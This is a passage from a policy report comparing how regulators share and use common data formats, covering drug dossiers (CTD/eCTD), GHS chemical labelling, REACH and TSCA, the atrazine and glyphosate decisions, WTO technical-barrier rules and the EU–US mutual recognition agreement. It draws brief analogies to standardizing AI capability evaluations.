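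However, the company writes all the summaries. If it leaves the uterus weights out of the overview, a reviewer short of time may never reach the table. Even if she does, she may not recognize the weights as a warning of cancer, as happened with the real heart drug.

### From paper to required electronic files

In the electronic version, the eCTD, each document is a separate file. An index records where each file belongs and whether it is new or replaces an earlier one. If the company changes the tablets' bottle, it replaces only the files about the bottle. An annex to the guideline explains how finely to divide the documents. The company should keep the same division for the life of the dossier so that replacements match the originals.

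American companies could file electronically from 2003, according to FDAnews' *FDA Updates Format for Electronic Submissions Using eCTD Specs*. ProPharma Group's *FDA Sets A Deadline For Electronic Submission Of Drug Applications* (2015) reports that 87% of submissions related to new drug applications used the eCTD by the end of 2014. The FDA waited until May 2015 to announce that the format would become compulsory, giving companies two years' notice for marketing applications and three years' for applications to begin commercial clinical trials. Since those deadlines, it has refused to process submissions in other formats, except for some exempt types. The requirement probably cost most large companies little, because they had already switched.

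Other countries have since begun accepting the eCTD, and many require it. RAPS's *Fundamentals of Pharmaceutical and Biologics Regulations* lists Canada, China, Jordan, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, South Korea, Switzerland and the United Kingdom among those that accepted it by early 2025.

### Do regulators with the same file decide the same way?

Officials from the two agencies compared the decisions both had made on 107 new medicines between 2014 and 2016. The agencies agreed on 91% at first, and on 98% once companies had resubmitted applications or asked for a second look (Kashoki, Hanaizi and colleagues, 2019, *A Comparison of EMA and FDA Decisions for New Drug Marketing Applications*).

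At the end, the EMA had approved two medicines that the FDA still had not, the fertility drug corifollitropin alfa and ataluren, a treatment for a muscle-wasting disease, according to Brennan (2019), in *EMA and FDA Historically Agree on Just About Every New Drug Approval*. In eight other cases, the FDA turned down a drug that the EMA approved, then approved it later. Most of the FDA's second-round approvals relied on extra data that the EMA had already seen in its first review. The EMA can pause a review to ask a company for more data, so some of these early disagreements came from differences in procedure.

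The agencies disagreed most often because they drew different conclusions about whether the medicine worked. The second most common reason was that they had different clinical data. Companies often applied to the FDA first, so the EMA might see an additional trial or longer follow-up of the same patients. A legal summary of the study by Grégoire Paquet and a co-author also mentions disagreements about the reliability of data and about manufacturing.

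The FDA and the EMA read the evidence for glutamine, a sickle cell drug, very differently, though this case falls outside the study period. The FDA approved it in 2017 because patients who took it in a trial made fewer hospital visits for painful crises than those on placebo. In 2019 the EMA's committee concluded that the main study hadn't shown that the drug reduced either crises or hospital visits.

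Agencies can also approve the same medicine for different patients. For example, one might approve it for everyone with a cancer, and the other only for people whose first treatment has failed. Kühler, Bujar and colleagues, in *To what degree are review outcomes aligned for new active substances (NASs)*, looked at 52 medicines that companies had submitted to both agencies within about three months, so the evidence was probably the same. For 33 of these, the company had asked both agencies to approve the same use. The agencies approved the same use for 24 of the 33, or 73%.

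Studies of other groups of medicines found less agreement. *Discrepancies in the therapeutic indications granted* reports notable differences in the approved use for 15 of 36 new cancer drugs (42%). The differences didn't seem to come from one agency having more mature data. A 2026 conference abstract, *EMA vs FDA approvals of innovative medicines*, covers 300 uses that both agencies had approved and classes 17% as equivalent in scope. The EMA's version was narrower in 59% and the FDA's in 24%.

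These percentages aren't directly comparable, because the samples differ and researchers have to decide how large a difference between two labels must be to count. But a patient in Europe and one in the United States can have different access to a medicine that both agencies have approved.

Agencies can also use the same trial in different ways. In *FDA first to global follow-on*, Yeh Hyun Kim and colleagues studied cancer drugs approved through the FDA's faster routes. In 19 of 28 later decisions (68%), the EMA relied on the same main trials as the FDA but differed on at least one of three points: which outcome mattered most, which patients to count, and when to cut off the data. Faster approvals often rest on early results, so this sample probably contains more disagreement than a random one would.

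### How much of the agreement comes from the format?

Both agencies used the CTD throughout 2014 to 2016, so the 107 applications include none without it for comparison. The EMA attributes the agreement to "expanded investment in dialogue and cooperation since 2003", including joint working groups and scientific advice that a company can get from both agencies at once. But the CTD also became compulsory in Europe in 2003, so even a rise in agreement after that date wouldn't show whether the CTD or the cooperation had caused it.

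Companies also plan for both markets. They ask regulators in advance what evidence to provide, follow ICH guidelines on how to produce it, and often drop drugs that look likely to fail. The sample excludes medicines that companies submitted to only one agency.

Some agreement would also occur by chance, because agencies approve most applications that reach a decision. If two agencies each approved 95% of applications at random, they would agree on 0.95² + 0.05², or about 90.5%. The agencies' actual approval rates may have been lower, but 91% agreement is less impressive than it sounds. The agreement on approved uses is more informative, because there are many possible uses and two agencies would rarely pick the same one by chance.

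The format still saves work. Cauchon, Moore and Potter (2021), in *ICH Quality Guidelines*, say that it has "revolutionized" review for regulators and industry, and that companies spend less time rearranging information. To measure any effect on decisions, researchers would need to compare countries that adopted the CTD at different times and account for the other cooperation that came with it.

### What a tidy file can hide

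A standard structure makes missing evidence easier to notice. A reviewer knows where the long-term cancer study belongs and can look for the company's reasons if that section is empty. Software can also catch some gaps. FDA's archived web page *Electronic Common Technical Document (eCTD)* announced automatic checks on the study data in Modules 4 and 5 from September 2021, and submissions that failed could be rejected.

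But software that checks whether a table of rat weights is present and correctly labelled can't verify that anyone weighed the rats. IBT's invented weights would have fitted into Module 4. The report of a weak trial also has much the same headings as the report of a strong one. A common template for the reports that AI developers publish with their models would have the same limitation.

### Keeping the format common

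Regional requirements remain in the common modules. Module 3 has a section, 3.2.R, for additional quality information specific to a region. American law requires analyses that combine the results of all the trials, and companies usually put these in Module 5. Japanese reviewers work mainly from the quality summary in Module 2, while reviewers elsewhere use it more as a guide to Module 3. Cauchon and colleagues point out that Japan therefore needs a different level of content under the same heading.

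The electronic format also has region-specific requirements. Version 4.0 of the eCTD, which the ICH agreed on in December 2015, makes it easier to reuse a document across applications. But the FDA publishes its own vocabulary and specifications for Module 1, and the EMA has a separate implementation guide and vocabularies.

Regulators are also switching at different times. Japan expected to require version 4.0 by 2026, according to DIA Global Forum's *eCTD v4.0*. *FDA, EMA officials encourage companies to pilot eCTD 4.0* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that the FDA has accepted it for new applications since September 2024 and will require it by 2029. The EMA opened voluntary use in December 2025 and had planned to make it compulsory in 2027. A pilot then ran into technical problems, according to *Digitalisation initiatives affecting centralised procedure submissions* (Duta Mare, Puusaari and Griniene).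 The software vendor EXTEDO now gives early 2028 as the date for new EU-wide applications, more than 12 years after the ICH agreed on the standard. Until the switch is complete, a company may have to prepare the same dossier in two electronic versions.

The ICH is rewriting its 2002 rules for the quality part of the dossier. Under the draft, M4Q(R2), companies would move their explanations into Module 2 and use Module 3 to store technical data (Loebel, 2026, *As eCTD 4.0 Adoption Inches Forward*). This should make the data easier to search by computer and to update during a medicine's life.

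The ICH endorsed the draft in May 2025, but its members consulted on it at different times. Britain published its consultation in August 2025, and the United States didn't ask for comments until January 2026, with a deadline of 23 March (Federal Register, 2026). By mid-February the EMA had already posted 145 pages of comments on its website, according to the news item *ICH M4Q(R2)*.

PhRMA, the American drug makers' association, supports the revision, but industry groups want all regions to introduce it at the same time (RAPS's *Industry calls for synchronized implementation of ICH M4Q(R2)*). If one region starts two years before another, companies will again have to arrange the same manufacturing data in two ways. Medicines for Europe, which represents generic drug makers, has asked how regulators will coordinate the new content rules with the move to version 4.0. The ICH aims to finish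 the guideline in June 2027 (Docuvera's *What ICH M4Q(R2) Demands From Your CMC Content Architecture*), only months before the EU's new date for version 4.0.

Some evidence suggests that regional differences have stayed modest. A 2024 study for the ICH asked authorities and companies how faithfully regulators apply its guidelines, and the EMA says the study found no "unjustified modifications" in the EU. The companies' answers largely matched the authorities', which makes the result more believable. But the study covers ICH guidelines in general, and a regional addition can be justified under local law and still require a company to prepare another document.

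## Same data, different labels and decisions

Governments that accept the same study in the same format can still put different warnings on the chemical or make different decisions about its use. Warnings in many countries follow the Globally Harmonized System (GHS), the UN's scheme of hazard categories. Decisions depend on domestic law, which differs greatly between the European Union and the United States.

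### Hazard classes and building blocks

Before the Globally Harmonized System (GHS), a solvent could count as flammable in one country but not in another, so its maker had to print different labels. At the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, governments asked for a single system by 2000 if feasible. The UN published the first edition of the GHS in 2003 and revises it every two years.

A hazard class is a kind of harm, such as catching fire or causing cancer. The United Nations' *Globally Harmonized System of Classification and Labelling of Chemicals (GHS)* (2023) has 17 chapters on physical hazards, ten on health hazards and two on environmental hazards. Most classes contain several categories, and Category 1 is the most hazardous. Each category usually has its own combination of pictogram, signal word ("Danger" or "Warning") and hazard statement, such as "Toxic if swallowed".

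The GHS doesn't require testing. A company classifies its product from existing data, which can come from any scientifically validated method. A missing warning can therefore mean either that a chemical passed its tests or that nobody ran them.

Countries can choose which of the classes and categories to adopt. Transport regulators, for example, have left out long-term health effects such as cancer because of the exposures they expect during transport. But a country that adopts a category may not change its cut-off values, and it should also adopt every more hazardous category in that class. For example, a country can stop after Category 4, but it shouldn't leave out Category 2, and it may not move the line between Categories 3 and 4.

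### A lethal dose of 2,500 milligrams

Acute oral toxicity categories, for example, are based on the LD50, the dose that kills half the test animals, in milligrams per kilogram of body weight. EU rules and US workplace rules use the same first four categories and leave out the fifth.

| Oral LD50 (mg/kg) | UN category | Hazard statement | Adopted in the EU and US workplaces? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 | 1 | Fatal if swallowed | Yes |
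| Over 5, up to 50 | 2 | Fatal if swallowed | Yes |
| Over 50, up to 300 | 3 | Toxic if swallowed | Yes |
| Over 300, up to 2,000 | 4 | Harmful if swallowed | Yes |
| Over 2,000, up to 5,000 | 5 | May be harmful if swallowed | No |

A substance with an oral LD50 of 2,500 mg/kg in rats is in Category 5 under the full UN system. The same rat test result gives it no acute oral classification in the EU, where the scale ends at 2,000 mg/kg, according to REACHOnline's copy of the EU criteria, *Criteria for classification of substances as acutely toxic*. The US scale ends at the same point in *Health Hazard Criteria (Mandatory)*, the rules of the workplace safety agency OSHA.

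If people were as sensitive as rats, 2,500 mg/kg would be 175 grams for a 70-kilogram adult but only 30 grams for a 12-kilogram toddler. The UN intended Category 5 for substances that are dangerous mainly to vulnerable people. A country that leaves out Category 5 has decided, without disputing the data, that the warning isn't worth the space on the label or would distract from more serious ones.

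The EU and the United States can still disagree about mixtures. Both estimate a mixture's toxicity from its ingredients with the formula

100 / ATE(mixture) = Σ (Cᵢ / ATEᵢ)

where Cᵢ is the percentage of each ingredient and ATEᵢ is its acute toxicity estimate, usually the LD50. Suppose half of a cleaning fluid is an ingredient with an LD50 of 1,200 and the other half is the substance with 2,500. The American rules, like the UN's, count both ingredients. The result is about 1,620 mg/kg, which is Category 4, so the label has to read "Harmful if swallowed". The EU counts only ingredients that fall into one of its four categories. It ignores the second ingredient, gets 2,400 mg/kg and requires no such warning.

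Labels can vary even within one country. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) labels pesticides under its own older scheme, in which a product with an oral LD50 of 2,500 mg/kg gets the signal word "Caution". UNITAR (2024), the UN's training and research institute, notes that countries choose which sectors to cover as well as which categories. A country that has adopted the GHS for factories may not use it for farm chemicals.

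### Who applies the GHS, and how differently

In March 2025 the GHS was not yet operational in more than 120 countries, most of them developing countries or economies in transition, according to UNITAR (2025). The UN has 193 members, so at most about 70 were using it. Governments had aimed to have it in operation by 2008, and in 2023 they agreed on 2030 instead. Research summarized by PreventionWeb links the delay to low incomes and weak regulatory capacity. Countries that trade less were also less likely to adopt it.

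Sea transport is an exception because the code that applies the GHS to dangerous goods at sea is mandatory for 166 countries, according to *GHS implementation*, a UNECE page archived in 2020. A drum of poison can therefore arrive by sea with the right symbol in a country that doesn't require its own factories to use one.

Countries that do apply the GHS often follow different editions. Cefic, the European chemical industry's association, reported in *GHS Implementations report 2019* that Argentina used the fifth edition and Australia the third. The eleventh edition came out in September 2025 and added a hazard class for substances that contribute to global warming, according to CIRS's *The 11th revised edition of the UN GHS officially released*. Each government now has to decide whether to adopt it.

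Some jurisdictions add classes of their own. In 2023 the EU created classes for endocrine disruptors, which interfere with hormones, and for substances that persist in the environment and either build up in living things or spread easily through water. Companies have had to apply these classes to new substances since May 2025 and to new mixtures since May 2026, and they have until November 2026 to apply them to substances already on the market. A product's label may therefore warn of "endocrine disruption in humans" in France but not in Canada. The United States has added combustible dust, according to GHS Pictograms' *UN GHS implementation by country* (2026).

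Countries that use the same categories can still put a substance in different ones. *Classified Chemicals in Accordance with the Globally Harmonized System* (Yazid, Ta and Mokhtar, 2020) compared the official lists of the EU, Japan, Malaysia and New Zealand. The lists matched for 54% of classifications for cancer, 66% for genetic damage and 37% for harm to reproduction. Assessors may have worked from different data or judged the same data differently, and some lists may have been out of date.

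Official lists cover only a fraction of chemicals. Britain's binding list had entries for an estimated 9,000 substances in March 2025, according to UNITAR. The manufacturer or importer classifies most others. In the EU, according to *Fulfilling the criteria for CLP classification*, companies notify the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) of their classifications and the agency keeps an inventory. Two companies that sell the same substance in the same market can therefore print different warnings.

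### REACH and the Toxic Substances Control Act

Besides requiring warning labels, regulators can restrict a chemical itself. The EU does this mainly through a 2006 regulation called REACH, and the United States does it through the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) of 1976, which Congress rewrote in 2016.

Under REACH, a company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must register it with ECHA before selling it. It must also supply safety data, and the requirements increase at 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes. The rules apply to old chemicals as well as new ones, although companies had until 2018 to register the last of the old ones.

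TSCA has no such minimum. When it took effect, about 62,000 chemicals were already in use, and their makers could keep selling them without testing them. A company must notify the EPA at least 90 days before manufacturing a new chemical and submit the data it has, which may include no toxicity tests. The EPA can order tests but must explain why it needs them. Since 2016, it has also had to reach a finding on every new chemical before manufacture starts, and if it has too little information, it must restrict the chemical until it gets more. That change moved some of the burden onto companies, but only for new chemicals.

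The common summary that European companies must prove their chemicals safe, while American regulators must prove them dangerous, is roughly true of data but only partly true of bans. For a limited list of substances of very high concern, REACH makes companies apply for permission and justify each use. But for an ordinary restriction, a member state or ECHA must show an unacceptable risk that needs action across the EU. In consumer products, a substance's classification as a proven or presumed cause of cancer, genetic damage or reproductive harm can be enough to restrict it. The European Commission used this shortcut in 2018 to limit 33 substances in clothes and shoes.

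In the United States, the EPA must find that a chemical presents an "unreasonable risk" before restricting it. Until 2016, it also had to choose the least burdensome remedy. A court overturned most of its 1989 asbestos ban in 1991, largely because the agency hadn't shown that milder measures would fail. The 2016 law removed the least burdensome requirement and barred the EPA from considering costs when judging whether a risk is unreasonable. Although the EPA and the EU had access to the same evidence that asbestos causes cancer, the EPA didn't ban the last type still imported into the country until 2024, about two decades after the EU's ban took full effect.

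Both systems have been changing, mostly towards lighter rules. In July 2025, the Commission proposed to simplify chemical labelling. It also planned to propose a revision of REACH that year, but its internal scrutiny board rejected the impact assessment in September, which delayed the proposal. Also in September, the EPA proposed to change how it evaluates risk under TSCA. It would make a separate finding for each use of a chemical, rather than one for the chemical as a whole as under its 2024 rule, and it could take account of the protective equipment workers wear. A solvent might then pass for use in factories because the EPA assumes that workers wear gloves and respirators. In January 2026, Republicans in the House of Representatives published a draft bill to amend TSCA, partly to speed up reviews of new chemicals.

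### When the hazard alone decides

The European shortcut for clothes is a hazard-based decision, in which a chemical's classification triggers the restriction. In a risk-based decision, regulators also estimate how much of the chemical people will be exposed to. EU pesticide law has a stronger hazard-based rule, which bars any active ingredient classified as a known or presumed human carcinogen unless exposure is negligible. The EPA would use the same finding to calculate how many extra cancers to expect.

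Hazard-based rules are quicker, and regulators don't have to guess how carefully farmers will follow instructions. But a hazard category may reveal little about dose. The acute toxicity scale ranks chemicals by potency, but the cancer categories rank them by the strength of the evidence, so a chemical that causes tumours only at enormous doses can be in the same category as one that causes them at tiny doses. *Recommendations on dose level selection for repeat dose toxicity studies* argues for defining a hazard by both the effect and the exposure that causes it, and criticizes the GHS for not always doing so.

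Most EU decisions are still risk-based, and American law contains some hazard-based rules, so neither label fits a whole jurisdiction. Two weedkillers show how much depends on the details. The EU and the US regulate them under separate pesticide laws, rather than REACH or TSCA, and those laws require companies to supply extensive data.

### Atrazine: a different legal test

Farmers use atrazine mainly on maize. It dissolves and moves easily through soil, so it turns up in groundwater and streams. EU governments voted in 2003 to end its approval, and the Commission adopted the decision in March 2004. The EPA decided, also in 2003, that American farmers could keep using it, with extra monitoring of water. They still apply roughly 30,000 tonnes a year.

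Atrazine lost its EU approval because its makers couldn't show that it would stay below the legal limit over large areas, not because the EU concluded that it was too toxic. The limit is 0.1 micrograms per litre for any single pesticide in drinking water or groundwater, whatever its toxicity. Governments chose that figure in 1980 as a stand-in for zero, close to the smallest amount laboratories could then detect.

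The American limit for atrazine in drinking water is 3 micrograms per litre, which the EPA derived from toxicity studies. Water with 1 microgram per litre meets that limit but exceeds the EU's limit of 0.1. American pesticide law also requires the EPA to weigh economic and social benefits, so the agency had to consider what maize growers would lose without atrazine. The two governments could therefore have reached opposite decisions even if they had agreed on every measurement.

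Some of the evidence on atrazine was disputed. In 2002 the biologist Tyrone Hayes reported that very low doses made male frogs develop female or mixed sex organs. The EPA asked for more studies. Syngenta, the manufacturer, paid for them, and they found no such effect. In 2007 the agency concluded that atrazine didn't harm frogs' sexual development. Critics accused the agency of dismissing independent work and of meeting Syngenta privately dozens of times. The dispute affected how people judged the American decision, but the European decision would have been the same without the frog research.

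The EPA has also reached different conclusions from largely the same experiments. To protect plants in streams and lakes, it proposed a level of concern of 3.4 micrograms per litre in 2016, raised it to 15 in 2020, proposed 3.4 again in 2022 and settled on 9.7 in 2024. Three administrations held office during those years. The agency changed which experiments it counted and how it treated uncertainty.

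In November 2025 the World Health Organization's cancer agency, IARC, classified atrazine as probably carcinogenic to humans. The EPA had classified it as not likely to be carcinogenic. IARC identifies hazards, and governments decide whether to act on them.

### Glyphosate: a dispute about the evidence

European and US regulators reached the same conclusion on glyphosate, the world's most widely used weedkiller. The main scientific disagreement is between them and IARC, which classified it as probably carcinogenic in March 2015. That November, EFSA concluded that it was unlikely to pose a cancer hazard, and ECHA declined to classify it as a carcinogen in 2017 and again in 2022. The EPA also considers it unlikely to cause cancer.

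IARC and the regulators counted different studies, which explains their disagreement better than the reason officials often give, that IARC assesses hazard and regulators assess risk. That reason can't be the whole explanation, because ECHA also assessed hazard and reached the opposite conclusion from IARC. IARC uses only publicly available evidence, while regulators also had full reports of unpublished industry studies, most of them done under Good Laboratory Practice. IARC also gave weight to studies of finished weedkillers and of farm workers with heavy exposure.

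The EPA and IARC also interpreted some of the same studies differently. In a 1983 mouse study of glyphosate done for Monsanto, kidney tumours appeared in no males that were untreated or given the low dose, one given the middle dose and three given the high dose. In 1985, EPA scientists treated this as a sign that glyphosate might cause cancer. A pathologist engaged by Monsanto then reported a tumour in one untreated mouse, which made the pattern look more like chance, and by 1991 the EPA no longer held this view. In 2015, IARC looked at the trend across the doses and counted it as evidence that glyphosate can cause cancer. Harmonizing the test method can't settle a dispute over whether one mouse had a tumour.

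EFSA and the EPA even set different safe daily intakes. Both started from studies in pregnant rabbits and divided the highest dose without harm by 100, but EFSA put that dose at 50 mg/kg and the EPA put it at 100 mg/kg. A 60-kilogram person can safely consume 30 mg a day according to EFSA and 60 mg according to the EPA. Normal diets contain so much less than either amount that the difference hasn't affected a decision.

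In 2023, EU governments twice failed to reach the required majority for or against renewing glyphosate's approval, so the Commission had to decide, and it renewed the approval for ten years. Here the split was political, since every government had the same EFSA assessment. In the United States, juries awarded large sums to users with lymphoma, and in 2022 a federal appeals court threw out the EPA's finding on human health because the agency hadn't followed its own cancer guidelines. Glyphosate stayed on the market throughout.

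If ECHA had agreed with IARC and classified glyphosate as a presumed human carcinogen, the EU's hazard-based rule would have made it very hard to renew the approval, whatever the exposure. The EPA could have accepted the same classification and kept glyphosate on the market with restrictions. Everyone involved in a European classification therefore has a strong reason to fight over it, because it nearly decides whether the product can stay on the market.

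Trust in the evidence also suffered in late 2025, when a journal retracted an influential review from 2000 that had found glyphosate safe. Court documents had shown that Monsanto employees probably helped write it without being named as authors. The retraction supports the critics' view that regulators should look closely at who produced the evidence they share, but it doesn't show that the regulators' assessments were wrong, since these rest on many other studies.

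### Failure or purpose

People who see these differences as a failure can point to the cost to trade. A 2018 working paper for the OECD put the average cost of technical barriers to trade in chemicals at 9.3% of the goods' value. Some of that is unavoidable because it pays for useful protection. But differing labels can also mislead a worker who crosses a border, finds no warning on a familiar drum and concludes that the contents are harmless. The GHS was supposed to prevent this, and the UN text includes the hope of an eventual "fully harmonized situation".

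The opposite view is that governments agreed to share facts so that they could keep their own level of protection. The same UN text leaves risk assessment procedures and decisions such as workplace exposure limits to national authorities. The OECD also accepts that countries may set their own levels of environmental protection, within their international obligations. If MAD had required a common decision on atrazine, either Europeans would have had to accept it in their groundwater or American farmers would have had to give it up. Probably neither side would have agreed to that, and without an agreement companies would have lost the savings from shared data.

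The second view is persuasive where governments want different things. How much weedkiller to allow in drinking water is partly a question of values, so the EU's limit is legitimate even though toxicologists wouldn't have chosen it. The same goes for leaving out Category 5. But the second view is a poor defence of official lists that agree on only 37% of classifications for reproductive harm. Whether a chemical can harm a fetus doesn't depend on the country, so at least some of those lists must be wrong or out of date.

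To tell the two kinds of difference apart, outsiders need to see which studies a government counted, how it interpreted them and which legal rule led to the decision. The atrazine decision is fairly easy to trace because the EU named the limit and the missing evidence. Without a similar record, governments that share results from dangerous capability evaluations won't know whether they disagree about what a model can do or about how much danger to accept.

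Governments can also decide together. In 1973, eight years before MAD, OECD countries agreed to restrict PCBs, a group of persistent industrial chemicals used in electrical equipment. By the mid-1970s they realized they couldn't deal with thousands of new chemicals a few at a time, so they began harmonizing the tests instead.

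## Trade law and agreements to recognize inspections

MAD binds only the countries that have joined it, and China hasn't. Trade law covers more countries, since the World Trade Organization (WTO) has 166 members, including China. Its Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (the TBT Agreement) requires them to base their product rules on international standards where these exist, but does little to make one government accept another's tests or inspections. Governments negotiate separate agreements for that, and the one between the EU and the United States, signed in 1998, initially failed in three of its six sectors.

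### The duty to use international standards

Suppose Brazil wants a compulsory safety rule for electric kettles. If a relevant international standard exists or is nearly finished, Article 2.4 of the TBT Agreement requires Brazil to use it, or the relevant parts of it, as a basis for the rule. Article 5.4 imposes a similar duty for procedures that check compliance, such as laboratory tests. A government therefore needs a reason to depart from a standard that kettle makers can treat as voluntary.

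Brazil has such a reason if the standard would be ineffective or inappropriate for the country's aim. The Agreement gives climate, geography and technological problems as examples. A standard written for dry kitchens might not protect people in the humid Amazon.

Under Article 2.5, if Brazil's rule follows the standard and serves one of the aims that the Agreement lists, such as safety, health or national security, WTO judges must presume that it isn't an unnecessary obstacle to trade. Another country can still try to prove that it is.

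The clauses on accepting foreign rules and tests are much weaker. Under Article 2.7, members are to give "positive consideration" to treating another country's regulations as equivalent to their own. Article 6.1 requires them to accept foreign test results "whenever possible", provided they are satisfied that the foreign procedures give the same assurance. They may first want to discuss whether the foreign laboratories are competent and will remain so. Article 6.3 encourages them to negotiate mutual recognition agreements. A government that isn't satisfied can refuse under any of these clauses, whereas under MAD it must accept a study that meets the three conditions.

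### Peru's sardines

A dispute over canned fish showed how much legal weight a voluntary standard can acquire. A 1989 EU regulation allowed only one species, found mainly around European coasts, to be sold as "sardines". Peru canned a related Pacific species. The standard set by the Codex Alimentarius Commission, the UN's food standards body, covered 21 species and let sellers call the other species sardines with a qualifier, such as "Pacific sardines".

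Peru complained in 2001, and the Appellate Body, which heard appeals in WTO disputes, ruled for Peru the next year. The EU had argued that the standard didn't count because Codex hadn't adopted it by consensus. The Appellate Body held that consensus wasn't necessary, according to a case summary by InforMEA, a UN information service on environmental law. It also held that the duty covers regulations older than the TBT Agreement. The EU regulation contradicted the Codex standard, so it couldn't be based on that standard.

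Peru still had to show that the Codex standard would protect European shoppers from confusion. It succeeded, partly because nobody had established that shoppers in most EU countries took "sardines" to mean only the European species. In 2003 the EU changed its regulation to let importers sell the Peruvian species as sardines if the label gave its scientific name.

The ruling means a government outvoted in a standards body may later have to follow the standard anyway. Its delegates therefore have a reason to fight over drafts they might once have let through.

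### Which bodies count as international

A second dispute, known as US–Tuna II, limited which standards have this effect. The United States restricted the "dolphin-safe" label in a way that kept it off most Mexican tuna. Mexico argued that a more lenient definition, agreed under a treaty on dolphins in the eastern Pacific, was an international standard. In 2012 the Appellate Body disagreed because the treaty body wasn't open to all WTO members. A country could join only if the existing parties agreed by consensus to invite it, and the Appellate Body wasn't convinced by Mexico's claim that the invitation was a formality.

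The legal blog post *Tuna* (2012) points out that the ruling was also generous in letting a body count as a standards body even if it has issued only one standard and mainly does other work.

The Appellate Body relied on six principles that the WTO's TBT Committee had agreed on in 2000:

- Transparency: everyone interested can see the work programme and the drafts, and has time to comment in writing.
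- Openness: the relevant bodies of all WTO members can take part at every stage.
- Impartiality and consensus: the process doesn't favour particular suppliers or countries, and tries to reconcile conflicting views.
- Effectiveness and relevance: the standard meets a real regulatory or market need.
- Coherence: the body avoids duplicating the work of others.
- Development: poorer countries get help to take part.

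Weiss (2016) concludes from these principles that a standard is international because of the process used to write it, not the name of the body that wrote it. His article appeared on the website of ASTM, an American standards organization whose standards benefit from that interpretation. European governments have tended to prefer bodies in which each country has a vote, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). *How Does the Regular Work of WTO Influence Regional Trade Agreements?* (McDaniels, Molina and Wijkström, 2018) examines how far 260 regional trade agreements had taken up the principles. It calls the 2000 decision arguably the committee's most important in more than two decades.

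By these criteria, UN Regulations on vehicles and the GHS have a fairly strong claim to be international standards, since any UN member can help write them. OECD Test Guidelines have a weaker claim, because countries outside the OECD can join MAD only if the OECD Council invites them, which resembles the problem with the dolphin treaty. The ICH also decides whom to admit. No WTO ruling appears to have settled whether either body's guidelines count as international standards. OECD members have to accept MAD data in any case, but a country outside the system could argue that trade law doesn't oblige it to use the Test Guidelines.

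The same would apply if a closed group of government institutes agreed on a test for dangerous AI capabilities. The institutes could open the group to all WTO members or take their method through ISO, but either would mean showing drafts to anyone interested. That is awkward when the test questions could help somebody make a weapon. The institutes could perhaps standardize how to run and score the test while keeping the questions secret.

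### Raising a concern in committee

Few disagreements about product rules go as far as the sardines dispute did. If a government drafts a rule that departs from international standards and could significantly affect trade, it must notify other WTO members and give them time to comment. A member that still objects can raise a "specific trade concern" in the TBT Committee, where the government explains its rule in front of the other members.

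According to WTO monitoring, the committee discussed 201 concerns in the year to mid-October 2025, 11 of which had come up many times before. It took up 79 at its 100th meeting in November 2026. At that meeting, Britain, Australia and Canada reported progress on their concerns about Indonesia's halal law, according to the WTO's *Director-General praises work of Technical Barriers to Trade Committee at 100th meeting* (2026). The OECD found that 26% of the concerns raised from 2015 to 2017 were about measures that cited environmental protection.

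The committee can't order anyone to change a rule, and the WTO's courts have become weaker. The Appellate Body hasn't functioned since 2019, because members couldn't agree on new appointments. A government that loses a case can now block the ruling by appealing to a body with no judges. Governments have done this 25 times, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026). Many losing governments choose not to appeal, and some members, including the EU and China, have set up their own appeals arrangement, which the United States hasn't joined. If a country with a complaint like Peru's won against the United States today, it might never get the ruling enforced.

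### The 1998 agreement between the EU and the United States

The EU and the United States signed their Mutual Recognition Agreement in May 1998. It had a general part and six annexes, each covering one sector.

| Annex | What each side was supposed to accept | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Telecommunications equipment | The other side's laboratory tests and certificates | Worked |
| Electromagnetic compatibility (whether devices interfere with each other) | The other side's laboratory tests and certificates | Worked |
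| Recreational boats | The other side's certificates | Worked |
| Electrical safety | The other side's laboratory tests and certificates | Never operated, and the EU suspended it |
| Medical devices | Some product reviews and factory audits | Never operated |
| Medicine factories | The other side's inspections | Began in 2017, covered the whole EU from 2019 |

In the first two sectors, American laboratories could test products against European rules, and European laboratories could test them against American rules. Each government had to accept the competence of the other's laboratories, but not the other's requirements. The US communications regulator was handing routine certification to private bodies at the time, so the annexes suited its plans. But in 2000 the EU began allowing self-certification for most telecommunications equipment, which made the annex less important for American exporters.

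The text of the electrical safety annex looked similar, but the annex failed because OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, insisted on assessing each European laboratory itself, while the EU thought approval by a European government should be enough. For medical devices, the EU relied on private companies called notified bodies to review products, whereas the FDA made the final decision on those sold in the United States. When the trial period ended, the FDA was not ready to rely on the notified bodies.

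Trade officials had pushed for the agreement, but the safety agencies had to carry it out and would be blamed if an unsafe product reached the market. The agreement let the agencies keep their legal authority to decide what was safe, so an agency with doubts could keep asking for more evidence until the deadline passed.

Recognition was easier where the rules already matched. Under a separate agreement on marine equipment, in effect since 2004, the EU and the United States accept each other's approvals for products such as ships' navigation equipment. Both had based their requirements on the same international shipping conventions.

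### What inspectors had to see before they relied on each other

Medicine inspectors check whether a factory keeps its equipment clean, follows its recipes and investigates bad batches. The 1998 annex gave the US and the EU three years to decide whether their inspection systems were equivalent. Each of the 15 countries then in the EU had its own inspectors, and the FDA wanted to assess each country separately. It had completed few of these assessments when the period ended in 2001. Ten more countries joined the EU in 2004. Inspection reports also often contain trade secrets, and the FDA faced legal limits on sharing these with foreign agencies.

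By the 2010s the FDA and European agencies had stronger reasons to cooperate. Companies had moved much of their production to India and China, where inspectors were scarce, while the agencies were still inspecting well-run factories on each other's territory. In 2012 Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to recognize foreign inspections and to share more information.

From 2014 FDA staff observed audits in which European officials checked another member state's inspectorate. These audits already existed, so the FDA didn't have to set up its own for every country. Its assessors looked at:

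- the inspectorate's legal powers, including what it could do about a bad factory
- its rules on conflicts of interest
- the training and number of its inspectors
- samples of their inspection reports
- how they behaved during an actual inspection.

The EU assessed the FDA in turn. The two sides amended the annex in 2017. That year the FDA also agreed to give the EU complete inspection reports, including trade secrets, and in November the FDA recognized the inspectorates of eight member states. It added the others in stages, finishing with Slovakia in July 2019, 21 years after the original agreement.

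European importers of most medicines then no longer had to retest each batch that had already passed its tests in the United States. Each side can still inspect a factory in the other's territory if it sees a reason to. The arrangement initially excluded vaccines and medicines made from blood plasma.

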